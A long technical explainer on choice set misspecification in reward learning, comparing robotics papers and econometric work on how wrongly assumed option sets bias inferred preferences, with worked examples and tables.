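| Spilled | 0, ¼ | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | ¼ | 0.1 (asks) | 1 (guesses wrong) | 0.9 |
| Spilled | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0, ¼ | 1 | 0 (guesses right) | 0.1 (asks) | 0.1 |

In the third row, the user spills a quarter of the cup, the most she can. The learner wrongly includes emptying the cup among her options, so it assigns a 92 percent probability to her trying to keep the coffee in. This is a B2 error, and swapping the sets gives another loss instead of a gain.

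The first and third rows contain the same mistake about the same options, but it helps when the user wants the cup upright and misleads the robot when the user doesn't. Anyone hoping to benefit from an A2 error would have to know beforehand that the person's choice is the best in the larger set, and that depends on the reward the learner is trying to infer.

The contrast is sharper if each user does the same thing twice. Regret in the first two rows falls to zero, because the learner is now more than 90 percent sure of the truth with either set. In the third row it rises from 0.9 to 1, because a learner with the true set would now guess right without asking, while the learner with the wrong set is even more certain of the wrong answer. In the theorem, opposite errors cancel across different people, which doesn't protect a person whom the learner keeps misreading in the same way.

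### Designers who always err the same way

Even within the A classes, the theorem requires errors in both directions. It doesn't determine the average for A1 or A2 alone, and a designer who follows one rule for building $C_R$ will often produce only one of the two. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that systems that learn from demonstrations usually assume the person could have shown any feasible path. Such a learner can include too many feasible paths in $C_R$ but never too few. If half the coffee users want the cup upright and half want it spilled, a designer who always assumes they have all five options has an average regret of 0.4, from the first and third rows.

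Economists have found errors that go mostly in one direction in simulated data. In 2015 simulations of environmental valuation by Li and colleagues, simulated people ruled out options that failed a cutoff, such as a maximum price or distance. Models that left out these cutoffs or described them wrongly underestimated the benefits to people by 30 to 50 percent.

In one special case, leaving options out does no harm. Campbell removed the luxury brands from a dataset of car sales from 1971 to 1990 and counted anyone who bought one as having bought nothing on the list. In the simplest model, where all buyers share the same tastes apart from random noise, this shifts the apparent appeal of every remaining car by the same amount within a year. A separate constant for each year absorbs the shift, so the estimated tastes stay correct.

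When tastes vary, the shift differs from buyer to buyer, and a single constant can't correct for it. Campbell tested this on artificial sales that fitted the model perfectly, so the missing cars were the only source of error. In many of the years, estimates of how strongly buyers respond to a car's own price still changed by 20 to 30 percent.

People who interpret choices may have a consistent bias of their own. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (January 2026) reports six preregistered experiments in which 10,092 American adults predicted how much someone liked the option that person had chosen. Someone who picks from a large set is more likely to have found something they really like, but participants consistently underestimated how much the number of options matters. They mostly didn't think about it unless the researchers drew their attention to it, for example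 by having them recall the size of the set first. Misbach (2026), in *Choice Context Matters*, explains that an observer should learn less about preferences from a choice among a few options than from a choice among many, and that observers largely ignore this.

The participants were guessing other people's tastes, not designing robots. But a designer with the same habit would infer too much from every choice made from a small set, and these errors wouldn't be symmetric.

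### What the simulations leave open

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing sets at random is unrealistic. Their procedure also limits the sets to paths that are each the best one under some candidate reward. A clumsy person's demonstration may not be the best path under any reward, as when the coffee user spills three quarters of the cup. The experiments never show the learner a demonstration like that.

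Each class had the same number of runs, so the results don't show how often each kind of error would occur in practice. If B3 errors are rare and B2 errors are common, B3 errors may matter less overall despite their higher average regret. The paper omits the value of β, the sizes of the sets and the true weights, all of which affect the regret, so another team could repeat the design but couldn't check the exact figures.

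The simulated person always picks her best path, but the learner assumes she sometimes makes mistakes. In the coffee example, a user who never errs and spills nothing when she could have spilled a quarter must want the cup upright. A learner that assumed she was perfectly reliable would be certain of this, but with β at 5 it assigns a probability of only 0.78. The wrong choice set raises this to 0.99, which partly makes up for the mistaken β. The "correct" learner in the experiments is underconfident for the same reason, which makes it easier for a learner with a wrong set to beat it. No learner can do better, on average over all the rewards a person might have, than one with the right options, β and prior.

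If people make mistakes, the theorem's second premise fails more often. Someone with five options will sometimes pick one that a person with two options doesn't have, even if both want the same thing. Her choice then depends on which options she has, and the errors no longer cancel exactly.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension of these experiments in 2025 or 2026, but recent work has studied related problems. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose controls limit what they can demonstrate, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm in only two dimensions. Its method rewards the robot for progress towards the goal and lets it find its own way there. A robot trained this way finished a real pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for one that imitated the demonstrations. The paper doesn't compare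 the method with a learner that knew the person's true options, so the result doesn't show how much worse a learner does with the wrong choice set.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) examines people who see both options but attend to some comparisons better than others. In one example with three items, for every pair, most people pick the better item, but the standard method ranks a worse item above a better one. More answers of the same kind wouldn't help. The error comes from uneven attention, not from a wrong assumption about which options people had.

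The closest independent test is still Jonnavittula and Losey's, from 2020. Their simulated people make mistakes and are limited for plausible reasons. In one world, the person wants to steer around lava but can see only a small area around her. Jonnavittula and Losey also had ten students teach a real robot arm three tasks with a joystick that made the desired motion hard to show. When the learner assumed the students could have demonstrated any motion, it learned to reproduce their flawed demonstrations, which is the kind of harm to expect from a B2 error. Jonnavittula and Losey measure regret against the best possible path, so it can't be negative, and their figures aren't comparable with the 0.228 from the grids.

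## Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

A designer who doesn't know the true choice set can still choose whether to assume too many options or too few, and two papers from 2020 give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large $C_R$, while Jonnavittula and Losey argue for a small one. Jonnavittula and Losey cite the other paper but don't mention the disagreement.

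### The case for a large set

Based on their five classes, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, though they did not test this advice. The more options the learner assumes, the more likely $C_R$ is to contain everything the person had. This makes A2 errors more common, but those seemed slightly helpful in the grid experiments. It also reduces B3 errors, which had by far the highest average regret.

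However, a larger set also makes B2 more common, because any added option may be better than everything the person could do. To see how much this matters, we can count cases in an example with five options, ranked from best to worst. The person has two of them, with every pair equally likely, and picks the better one. The learner assumes a set containing her choice and a random selection from the other four.

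| Options the learner assumes | Correct set | A1 | A2 | A3 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 10% | 37.5% | 15% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0 |

When the learner assumes all five options, B3 never occurs and A2 is at its most common, as Freedman and colleagues expect. But in 60 percent of cases the learner's best option is one the person didn't have, up from 25 percent when the learner assumes two options. The figure would be higher for a clumsy person, since the options she lacks tend to be the good ones.

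Weighting each class by its average regret in the grid experiments gives 0.04, 0.51, 0.54, 0.38 and 0.12 for the five rows. Regret is lower in the first and last rows than in the three between them. These figures are rough, since a single bad run accounts for half of the B3 average. Still, they suggest that both papers could be partly right, because assuming every option, or almost none, does better than assuming a haphazard handful.

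### The case for a small set

Jonnavittula and Losey make their case with three short proofs. They assume that the person always picks her best option, that the learner knows this, and that her choice is in $C_R$. They also assume that no two trajectories earn the same reward, so there is always a single best one. As in the limit of infinite β, the learner just keeps a list of the candidate rewards under which her choice is the best in the set:

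$$K(C) = \{\, r : c^* \text{ is the best option in } C \text{ under } r \,\}$$

An option that beats everything in a large set also beats everything in any smaller set that contains it. So adding options can only shorten the list, and removing them can only lengthen it:

$$C \subseteq C' \;\Rightarrow\; K(C') \subseteq K(C)$$

*Choice set misspecification* measures the learner's uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, which is zero when the learner is certain and highest when all candidate rewards are equally likely. The paper compares each learner with an ideal learner that knows the true choice set. A learner that overestimates the person's options keeps the same candidates as the ideal learner or fewer, so it is at least as confident. The paper calls this learner risk-seeking. A learner that underestimates the person's options keeps the same candidates or more, and the paper calls it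 risk-averse.

The proof relies on fewer candidates meaning lower entropy, which holds if the learner starts out with all candidates equally likely but can fail otherwise. For example, a learner that gives one candidate a probability of 90 percent and two others 5 percent each becomes less certain if it rules out the first, because the remaining two are equally likely.

The worst case for a large set arises when $C_R$ contains an option that the person lacked and would have preferred to the one she chose. Her choice is then not the best in $C_R$ under her true reward, so the learner rules that reward out. If her choice is the best under exactly one false candidate, the learner becomes certain of that candidate.

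In the worst case for a small set, $C_R$ contains only the option she chose. That option is the best in the set whatever she wants, so the learner can't rule out any candidate reward and its belief doesn't change.

The same reasoning gives a stronger guarantee than the worst case alone. If she makes no mistakes, her choice is the best in $C_H$ under her true reward, so it is also the best in any subset of $C_H$ that contains it. The learner therefore never rules out her true reward when $C_R$ is such a subset.

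This guarantee holds only if the learner's set is a subset of the options the person actually had, and a small set may not be. The clumsy coffee user from earlier can spill only three quarters of the cup or all of it, and wants none spilled. Suppose the learner assumes that she could have spilled either half or three quarters. When she spills three quarters, the learner rules out that she wants none spilled, because it wrongly assumes she could have spilled only half. The only options the learner can be sure she had are those it has seen her choose. Jonnavittula and Losey's own method adds noisier and simpler versions of her demonstrations, which she probably could have produced, but that is also an assumption.

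### Could she have done what she wanted?

If a person always picks the best option they have, assuming extra options does harm only if one of them is better than anything the person had. The disagreement is therefore about how often people can do what they really want.

For example, suppose the learner considers five amounts of coffee that a user might want spilled: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. Under each, an outcome is worse the further it is from the desired amount. Two users both want none spilled. One is the clumsy user, and the other has a cup holder with two positions, one that keeps the cup level and one that tips out three quarters of the coffee.

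| User | Could spill | Spills | Amounts she may want, given her true options | If the learner assumes all five options | If it assumes only her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | ¾, 1 | ¾ | 0, ¼, ½ or ¾ | ¾ | Any of the five |
| With the holder | 0, ¾ | 0 | 0 or ¼ | 0 | Any of the five |

The learner becomes certain in both cases if it assumes the large set. It is wrong about the clumsy user and right about the user with the holder, and it can't tell from its calculation which case it is in. With the one-option set, it learns nothing about either user.

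How much that matters depends on what the robot does when it is unsure. Let $p$ be the probability that a person could spill exactly the amount she wanted. A learner that assumes all five options is right with probability $p$. Suppose acting on a wrong belief carries a loss of 1, and the robot can find out what she wants by asking, which carries a loss of 0.1. The large set has an average loss of $1-p$. With the one-option set, the robot always asks, so its loss is 0.1. The large set is better only if $p$ is above 0.9.

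If the robot can't ask and has to guess among five equally likely candidates, it will be wrong four times out of five. The large set is then better whenever $p$ is above 0.2. Jonnavittula and Losey call the small set safer because it leaves the learner uncertain, but uncertainty protects people only if the robot can respond to it by acting cautiously.

Their argument fits their application well, which is helping people with disabilities steer a robot arm with a joystick. These people often can't produce the motion they want, so $p$ is low. But when someone picks from a short menu she has just read aloud, $p$ is close to 1, and it is sensible to assume she considered the whole menu.

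### Which learner is overconfident?

The two papers also seem to contradict each other about confidence. Freedman and colleagues subtract the entropy of the learner's belief from the entropy it would have had with the true set:

$$\Delta H = H(\text{belief with } C_H) - H(\text{belief with } C_R)$$

A positive number means the wrong set made the learner overconfident. In A1, where the learner assumes too few options, the average was +0.256, and the middle half of the runs lay between 0.115 and 0.415. In A2, where it assumes too many, the average was −0.256. B2 runs also tended to give negative numbers. In the experiment where the person considered only paths that end at the goal, adding one extra path to the learner's set gave −0.614. So in these experiments, learners that assumed too few options were overconfident and learners that assumed too many were underconfident, which is the reverse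 of the propositions.

Jonnavittula and Losey also ran simulations in four environments, varying how often the simulated people made mistakes. As the propositions predict, the learner that assumed any demonstration was possible was more confident than the ideal learner, and the learners that assumed small sets were less confident. They show these results only as graphs.

The propositions don't strictly apply to the grid experiments, where the learner expects errors that the simulated person never makes. Removing an option can raise or lower such a learner's confidence.

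Suppose a customer orders a latte, and the learner has two equally likely hypotheses about her. One is that she likes milky coffee. The other is that she doesn't care whether she gets a latte or water, but can't stand cappuccino.

| | Reward if she likes milky coffee | Reward if she can't stand cappuccino |
|---|---|---|
| Latte | 2 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 |
| Cappuccino | 1.9 | −5 |

With β at 1 and all three drinks in the set, the probabilities of ordering a latte are

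$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1+e^{1.9}} = 0.49 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+1+e^{-5}} = 0.50$$

The learner learns almost nothing from the order, and its belief that she likes milky coffee stays at 0.50. If the learner leaves the cappuccino out of the choice set, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.50, and its belief rises to 0.64.

This happens because she would often have ordered the cappuccino instead of the latte if she likes milky coffee, but almost never under the other hypothesis. Leaving the cappuccino out therefore makes her latte order more predictable only under the first hypothesis. With β at 10, this raises the belief that she likes milky coffee from 0.59 to 0.67. With β at 50, her choices are less noisy and the belief is 0.67 either way.

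The same formula gives the opposite result in the A1 coffee case, where assuming too few options made the learner less confident. Its belief in "upright" was 0.78 instead of 0.99.

Too many options can also make a learner less confident for a different reason, which is that false evidence cancels true evidence before it overwhelms it. Take the clumsy user with the original two hypotheses, "upright" and "spill", and add options that she never had one at a time:

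| Options the learner assumes | Belief in "upright" after she spills ¾ |
|---|---|
| ¾, 1 (her true set) | 0.78 |
| ½, ¾, 1 | 0.50 |
| ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0.22 |
| 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0.08 |

One extra option makes the learner as uncertain as it can be, but three leave it wrong and more certain than it was at the start. Something similar may explain the −0.614 in the goal experiment, where a single extra path counted as evidence against the truth. Because the learner can lose confidence before becoming confident in a wrong answer, a drop in confidence shouldn't reassure anyone who is choosing a large set.

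This can't account for A2, where the person did have the best option and larger sets usually give stronger evidence. When β is small and the rewards of different options are unrelated, the average squared shift in the log odds between two hypotheses is proportional to $1 - 1/n$ for a set of $n$ options. This factor is 0.5 for two options and 0.9 for ten. The rule may not hold for paths across the same grid, because they have a lot in common, and close rivals like the latte and the cappuccino may be frequent. The published figures don't include the value of β or the individual beliefs, so they don't show why at least three quarters of the A1 runs were overconfident.

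The two papers don't establish that either large or small choice sets generally cause overconfidence. Jonnavittula and Losey's rule holds for a learner that expects the person to make no mistakes and starts with no favourite among the possible rewards, and it held in their simulations.

### What economists know about subsets

Economists were already studying small choice sets in the 1970s, because the full sets could be too large for one calculation. A home buyer, for example, chooses among all the homes on the market. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), McFadden worked out when a researcher can use a handful of those homes instead.

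His result is for the logit model, which is the economists' name for the Boltzmann formula. The researcher draws a smaller set $D$ from the full set $C$. Let $\pi(D \mid x)$ be the probability of drawing exactly this $D$ if the person had chosen $x$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she chose $c$, given that the researcher ended up with $D$, is

$$P(c \mid r, D) = \frac{\pi(D \mid c)\,P(c \mid r, C)}{\sum_{x \in D} \pi(D \mid x)\,P(x \mid r, C)}$$

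Each $P(x \mid r, C)$ is a fraction with the same enormous sum underneath, so that sum cancels. Only the options in $D$ are left:

$$P(c \mid r, D) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta r(c) + \ln \pi(D \mid c)\big)}{\sum_{x \in D} \exp\big(\beta r(x) + \ln \pi(D \mid x)\big)}$$

This formula gives consistent estimates, which converge on the true values as the data grow. The only other requirement is that every option in $D$ could have led to the same $D$ if the person had chosen it. This holds even if the full set has a million options and people make all the mistakes the formula allows.

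The correction $\ln \pi$ often cancels because $\pi$ is the same for every option in $D$. Suppose a person buys one of ten homes, and the researcher forms $D$ from that home and two of the other nine, picked at random. There are 36 ways to pick the two, so $\pi$ is 1/36 whichever of the three homes the person bought. McFadden calls this property uniform conditioning. It also holds if the researcher fixes $D$ in advance and drops everyone who chose something outside it.

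Under one of the sampling rules in the paper, the term doesn't cancel. The researcher takes the home the person bought, plus one random home from each of the other neighbourhoods. If the old town has 10 homes, the suburb has 90, and buyers don't care which they get, nine out of ten will buy in the suburb because most of the homes are there. But each record has one home from each neighbourhood, so buyers seem to prefer the suburban home nine times out of ten. Without a correction, the researcher concludes that a suburban home is worth 2.2 more (the natural logarithm of 9).

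The correction removes this preference. The chance of drawing that particular suburban home was 1/90 if the person bought the old-town home, and the chance of drawing that old-town home was 1/10 if she bought the suburban one. The logarithms of these two chances again differ by 2.2, which accounts for the whole effect.

McFadden's result also supports assuming a small set, and it covers people who make mistakes, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs require a person who never errs. McFadden's result has limits, however.

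Consistency only describes what happens with large amounts of data, so a robot that has seen one demonstration can still go badly wrong with a perfectly good subset. This happened when the A1 coffee user spilled a quarter of the cup by mistake and the robot's belief in "upright" fell to 0.22. Dekker and Bansal find that uniform conditioning works at any sample size for learners that keep a full probability distribution over rewards, as a Bayesian robot does, although some information is always lost. Other ways of drawing the subset rely on having a lot of data. A smaller set also contains fewer comparisons to learn from. Dekker and Bansal mention a recommendation to sample at least an eighth of the full set and preferably a quarter, which is far more than one option.

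The cancellation also depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people treat similar homes as near-copies, the enormous sum no longer cancels cleanly, and economists need further corrections.

Recording people who chose something outside $D$ as having chosen nothing still distorts the estimates, as it did with the premium cereals. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference* studies a version of this problem in surveys that offer a "no purchase" option. Someone who ticks it may plan to buy a similar product that the survey doesn't list, but their answer looks like a lack of interest in the whole category.

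### When the subset depends on the choice

In McFadden's setting, the researcher knows the full set of options and discards most of them. A learner that doesn't know the person's options can't draw a random sample from them, so it needs another way to find a set that lies inside the true one.

In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) proposed using a shopper's past purchases as the assumed set of options. If her options stay the same from week to week, they must include everything she has bought before. Citing McFadden, they wrote that estimating preferences is not a problem as long as the assumed set lies inside the true one.

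Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, objected that this leaves out the correction. A set built from someone's purchases depends on what she bought, so there is no reason to expect uniform conditioning to hold.

A researcher who assumes too few options can infer the wrong preferences, even if every assumed option was really available. Suppose a shopper choosing between two chocolate bars, A and B, buys A nine times out of ten. The researcher looks at her latest purchase and one earlier one, and assumes that her only options were whatever she bought on those two trips. If she bought A both times, the assumed set has one option and the researcher learns nothing from her choice. Only records with one A and one B are informative. She is just as likely to buy A and then B as B and then A, so across many such shoppers, half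 of the latest purchases in these records are A and half are B. The researcher wrongly concludes that people like the two bars equally.

A longer history fixes this:

| Earlier purchases the researcher uses | Estimated share of A (true share 90%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 40 | 90% |

Guevara derives the correction that explains this. Suppose the person bought option $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, counting the latest purchase, and that her true probability of buying it is $P(i)$. Then

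$$\pi(D \mid i) = K_D\,\frac{n_i}{P(i)}$$

where $K_D$ is the same for every option in the set. As the history grows, the share of purchases that went to $i$ approaches $P(i)$, so the fraction becomes the same for every option and the correction cancels. This requires that the shopper's tastes, the options she considers and the features of those options (such as their prices) all stay the same throughout.

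Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the objection, credited Guevara with it, and repaired the method by adding a symmetry condition. A set of possible purchase histories is allowed only if every history in it would have led the researcher to build the same set. If a shopper bought A and then B (AB), the original method compared that history with AA, BA and BB. But if she had bought A twice, the researcher would have built a set without B, so the repaired method compares AB only with BA. This avoids the false conclusion in the chocolate example, but the method still can't learn which of two bars she prefers if their features never change.

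When Crawford and colleagues repeated their analysis of British chocolate purchases with the corrected choice sets, their conclusions stayed essentially the same. Their earlier simulations had also shown no clear bias from the mistake.

The choice between a large set and a small one mattered much more. When the set included every product, the estimates implied that a typical increase in advertising made a chocolate bar worth 52.5 pence more to shoppers, almost as much as the average price of 58 pence. The figure fell to 25.9 pence when the set included only the products each shopper had bought in the previous year. Nobody knows the true value, but the two estimates should have been close if shoppers considered every product.

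Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, tests using people's past choices in place of the set of options they considered. The test simulates 1,000 people who each consider 10 options out of 100. When the features of the options stayed fixed, five earlier choices were enough to recover the relative importance of two features with no clear bias. But the absolute weights were much too small, with a true weight of 0.5 estimated as 0.185. A learner with these estimates would know how people trade one feature off against the other, but would think their choices far noisier than they are. The chocolate researcher with a short history makes a similar mistake in thinking that A is only slightly more popular.

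When the features changed between choices, even the relative importance was off by 13 percent with five earlier choices. The bias shrank to 1 percent with 40, but by then most people had at some point chosen every option they considered, so the researcher was no longer working with a subset.

### Options the person never had

No comparable correction is available for a set that is too large. The enormous sum in the derivation of McFadden's formula cancels because every option in $D$ is also a term in that sum, but an option the person never had is not a term in the sum. She has zero probability of choosing that option, however good it is, yet the learner's formula gives it a positive probability.

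Crawford and colleagues work out what is missing. When $C_R$ contains all of $C_H$, the true probability of a choice is the learner's probability divided by a factor $q(r)$:

$$P(c \mid r, C_H) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C_R)}{q(r)}, \qquad q(r) = \frac{\sum_{x \in C_H} e^{\beta r(x)}}{\sum_{x \in C_R} e^{\beta r(x)}}$$

The factor is the probability that someone who had all of $C_R$ would choose an option in $C_H$. It is close to 1 if the extra options in $C_R$ are bad and close to 0 if they are much better than anything in $C_H$.

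For the shopper who notices only the flashy peanuts, $q$ is 0.73 if she likes flashy packs and 0.27 if she prefers more peanuts. The learner's probabilities for her purchase are the same, so dividing them by $q$ gives 1 in both cases and corrects the error.

But the learner needs $C_H$ to calculate $q$, and if it had $C_H$, it wouldn't need the larger set. McFadden's correction depends on how the researcher drew the sample, which the researcher knows, whereas this one depends on the person's options and her reward, both unknown to the learner. More data doesn't help, because the same factor is missing from every observation.

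The formula also explains why the damage depends on whether the extra options are attractive. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options, while the researcher's model included all five options for everyone. The options had a single feature, whose true weight was 2.

| Who lacked an option | Estimated weight (true value 2) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.01 |
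| 10% of people lacked a random option | 1.78 |
| 30% lacked a random option | 1.48 |
| 50% lacked a random option | 1.28 |
| 10% lacked their favourite, which was much better than the next best | 1.26 |

Wrongly assuming that a tenth of people could have had their favourite did about as much harm as wrongly assuming that half had some random extra option. The researchers tried giving each option its own constant and letting tastes vary from person to person. Letting tastes vary made the average weight nearly right when people lacked their favourite, but only because the model explained their odd choices with large differences in taste that didn't exist.

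In Guevara's 2026 simulation, a model that assumed people had considered all 100 options, rather than just their 10, overestimated the importance of one feature relative to another by 32 percent. When the model used the true sets, the error was below 1 percent.

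## Inferring the options from behaviour

To correct for options the person never had, the learner needs to know which ones she did have, and it would have to infer them from the same behaviour it uses to infer her tastes. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a survey of what researchers can learn from data under weak assumptions, explains why this is hard. A person's choice reveals her preferences if she considered everything available and picked what she liked best, but it reveals nothing about them if she considered only the option she picked. The researcher doesn't know which of these cases, or the many in between, produced the data.

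### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a canteen serves soup by the entrance and salad round a corner, and a diner orders soup on 70 percent of days. She may consider both every day and prefer soup, or she may prefer salad and take it whenever she thinks of it, which happens on 30 percent of days. If the days are independent, both explanations give every sequence of orders the same probability, so watching her for longer can't show which is right.

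Let $\phi$ be the probability that she considers the salad, and $p$ the probability that she picks soup when she considers both. She always considers the soup. Then

$$P(\text{salad}) = \phi\,(1-p) = 0.3$$

and all of these fit equally well:

| How often she considers salad | How often she picks soup when considering both | Reward of soup minus reward of salad (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
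| 75% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 25% | −1.10 |
| 30% | 0% | Minus infinity |

A learner that assumes she always considers both soup and salad picks the first row. The data alone are consistent with anything from a moderate preference for soup to an arbitrarily strong preference for salad.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

Economists often add a model of how people come to consider options. In one that Charles Manski proposed in 1977, the person always considers at least one default option and considers each other option with its own probability, independently of the rest. The canteen example already fits this model, with soup as the default, so the model alone isn't enough to infer the options. The researcher also needs something that varies, such as prices.

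Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams use prices to infer which options people consider. If the diner always compares both dishes, then in the usual models only the price difference matters, so raising the price of soup by 50 pence has the same effect as cutting the price of salad by 50 pence. But if she looks round the corner only when the soup seems expensive, raising the price of soup affects her more than cutting the price of salad. The size of this difference indicates how often she looks. The method assumes, among other things, that what people consider doesn't depend on their tastes once the researcher has accounted for their recorded characteristics.

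Barseghyan and Molinari (2023), in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, make a similar assumption about car insurance. Households in their model choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, for each of two kinds of cover. There are 30 combinations, and a household may overlook any of them. The model has two types of decision-maker, and they assume that within each type, the combinations a household considers don't depend on how strongly it dislikes risk. A household that never looked at a $1,000 deductible because it was so cautious would violate this assumption.

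Another approach is to find something that changes what people notice without changing what they like. Suppose the canteen puts up a sign for the salad on randomly chosen days, and the diner orders salad on 60 percent of those days. She orders salad only when she considers it, so she must pick it at least 60 percent of the time when she considers both. So she prefers salad, and we don't need to know how often she read the sign. However, an appetising photograph on the sign may change her taste as well as her attention.

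*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) describes several real studies that face the same objection. Michelle Goeree assumed in 2008 that advertising affects which computers people know about but not which they prefer. A 2016 study of English hospitals assumed that distance affects which hospitals a doctor offers but not which of those the patient prefers. If patients do mind travelling, the estimates will wrongly attribute some of their preferences to the doctor's filtering. Molinari warns that researchers often choose such assumptions because they want a single answer, not because the data support them.

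### Reporting a range instead

Barseghyan and colleagues assumed much less and accepted a less precise answer. They analyzed the deductibles that 111,890 American households chose for collision insurance from a list of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. They assumed that every household considered at least three of the five. Beyond that, they did not restrict which deductibles a household considered, and they allowed the set to depend on the household's attitude to risk.

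This still rules some things out. If a person considers at least $\kappa$ of $n$ options, at most $n-\kappa$ are missing. In the worst case she lacks her $n-\kappa$ favourites and takes the next one, so her choice is always among her $n-\kappa+1$ best options. Here, that means her top three. For any group of options $K$, it follows that

$$P(\text{choice is in } K) \le P(\text{at least one of her } n-\kappa+1 \text{ best options is in } K)$$

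The researcher keeps every distribution of tastes that satisfies these inequalities. If people might consider only one option, $\kappa$ is 1 and the right-hand side is always 1, so the inequalities don't rule out any distribution.

The next table shows how much a household with average risk aversion would pay, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

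| Assumption about the deductibles considered | Extra payment |
|---|---|
| At least three, otherwise anything | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, drawn at random, with sets of the same size equally likely | $115 to $117 |
| At least three, each deductible having its own probability of being considered | $211 to $216 |

The last two estimates are far more precise, but they contradict each other. Their precision comes from assumptions about which options households consider, and the data reject the assumption behind the $115 to $117 estimate. Studies that make the standard assumption, that everyone considers every option, have tended to find implausibly high risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues show that much lower risk aversion can also explain the choices if households overlook some deductibles.

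Behaviour can sometimes reveal that options were missing. In this dataset, going from a $100 to a $200 deductible saved a household the same amount in premiums as going from $200 to $250. If the saving is worth an extra $100 of risk, it should also be worth an extra $50, so anyone who prefers $200 to $100 should prefer $250 to $200. Yet 15.2 percent of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. In the usual models, random errors can't explain this pattern if every household considers all five deductibles, but it is easy to explain if many households never considered $100 or $250. Assuming also that the number of deductibles a household considers doesn't depend on its risk aversion, Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that at least 76 percent of households overlooked one or more of the deductibles.

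This evidence depends on a particular theory of what people want. A household that likes round numbers, or wants something in the middle of the list, could also choose $200 after considering all five options. The learner may therefore have the right choice set but lack the right reward hypothesis.

The range also depends on people choosing fairly consistently. When Barseghyan and colleagues added noise equal to 10 percent of the average price gap between neighbouring deductibles, the range for average risk aversion barely changed. At 50 percent, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice with a low β would have the same problem.

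### Three trips to buy cereal

Repeated choices can reveal more if each person's options stay the same. In the canteen, suppose half the diners know only about the soup, and the other half know about both options and pick soup 40 percent of the time. Soup gets 70 percent of orders, the same share as if everyone knew about both and picked soup 70 percent of the time. But over three lunches, 53 percent of diners order soup every time in the first case, compared with 34 percent in the second.

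*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) gives a general method for inferring people's choice sets from their choices. If many people buy a brand but each buys it rarely, it is probably well known, but people usually prefer something else. If a few people buy it again and again, it is probably little known but popular with those who consider it. The method estimates how common each choice set is and how often people choose each option from it.

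Inferring the options from behaviour requires at least three choices per person, and either a long record of choices or a small number of different option sets across people. Even with two options, three choices per person aren't enough if some people consider only the first, some only the second and some both. Five are enough in that case. With five brands and no restriction on which sets people consider, eleven purchases per person would be enough.

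Aguiar and Kashaev had only three purchases per household. They used scanner data from 2016 to 2018 on 47,509 American households that bought breakfast cereal on three consecutive shopping trips, usually about a week apart. They sorted the cereals into five brands (store brands, General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker and everything else) and divided the households into 34 markets by location and price. Five brands can form 31 different sets, but with three purchases per household they had to assume that no more than five of these sets occur in any one market.

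They estimate that about 40 percent of households considered all five brands, while 16 percent considered only one. About 58 percent considered Quaker, compared with roughly 80 percent for each of the others. In market 13, one of the five largest, the estimates differ greatly from the raw shares:

| Brand | Share of purchases if everyone considers all five | Share among households estimated to consider all five |
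|---|---|---|
| Store brands | 0.207 | 0.123 |
| General Mills | 0.269 | 0.219 |
| Kellogg | 0.293 | 0.097 |
| Quaker | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| All other brands together | 0.169 | 0.497 |

Kellogg falls from first place to fourth, and the group of other brands rises from 0.169 to 0.497. A learner that assumed every household had considered every brand would rank the brands quite differently from the households that actually had.

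Aguiar and Kashaev give no margin of error for the 0.497 figure because they have no way yet to calculate one when the sets are also estimates. In their simulations with 2,000 households, the method found all five sets correctly in 64 percent of runs with one pattern of sets and 29 percent with another. With 50,000 households, it did so in more than 93 percent of runs with either pattern. The cereal markets average about 1,400 households each.

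Data from more households wouldn't distinguish diners who know about the salad but can't stand it from diners who have never noticed it, because both always order soup. Aguiar and Kashaev rule out the first case by assuming that people sometimes choose each option they consider, at least 1 percent of the time in the cereal study. They describe the 16 percent who considered only one brand as extremely loyal customers. If a customer is loyal because she has tried everything else, her loyalty is strong evidence of her taste, but the method treats her as having had no choice.

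### When the options depend on taste

The comparison for market 13 is between all households and a subgroup that may have unusual tastes. In market 1, for example, the "other brands" category gets 13 percent of purchases among households that consider all five options, but 65 percent among those that consider everything except Quaker. So we can't assume that people who overlook a brand would behave like the rest if someone pointed it out.

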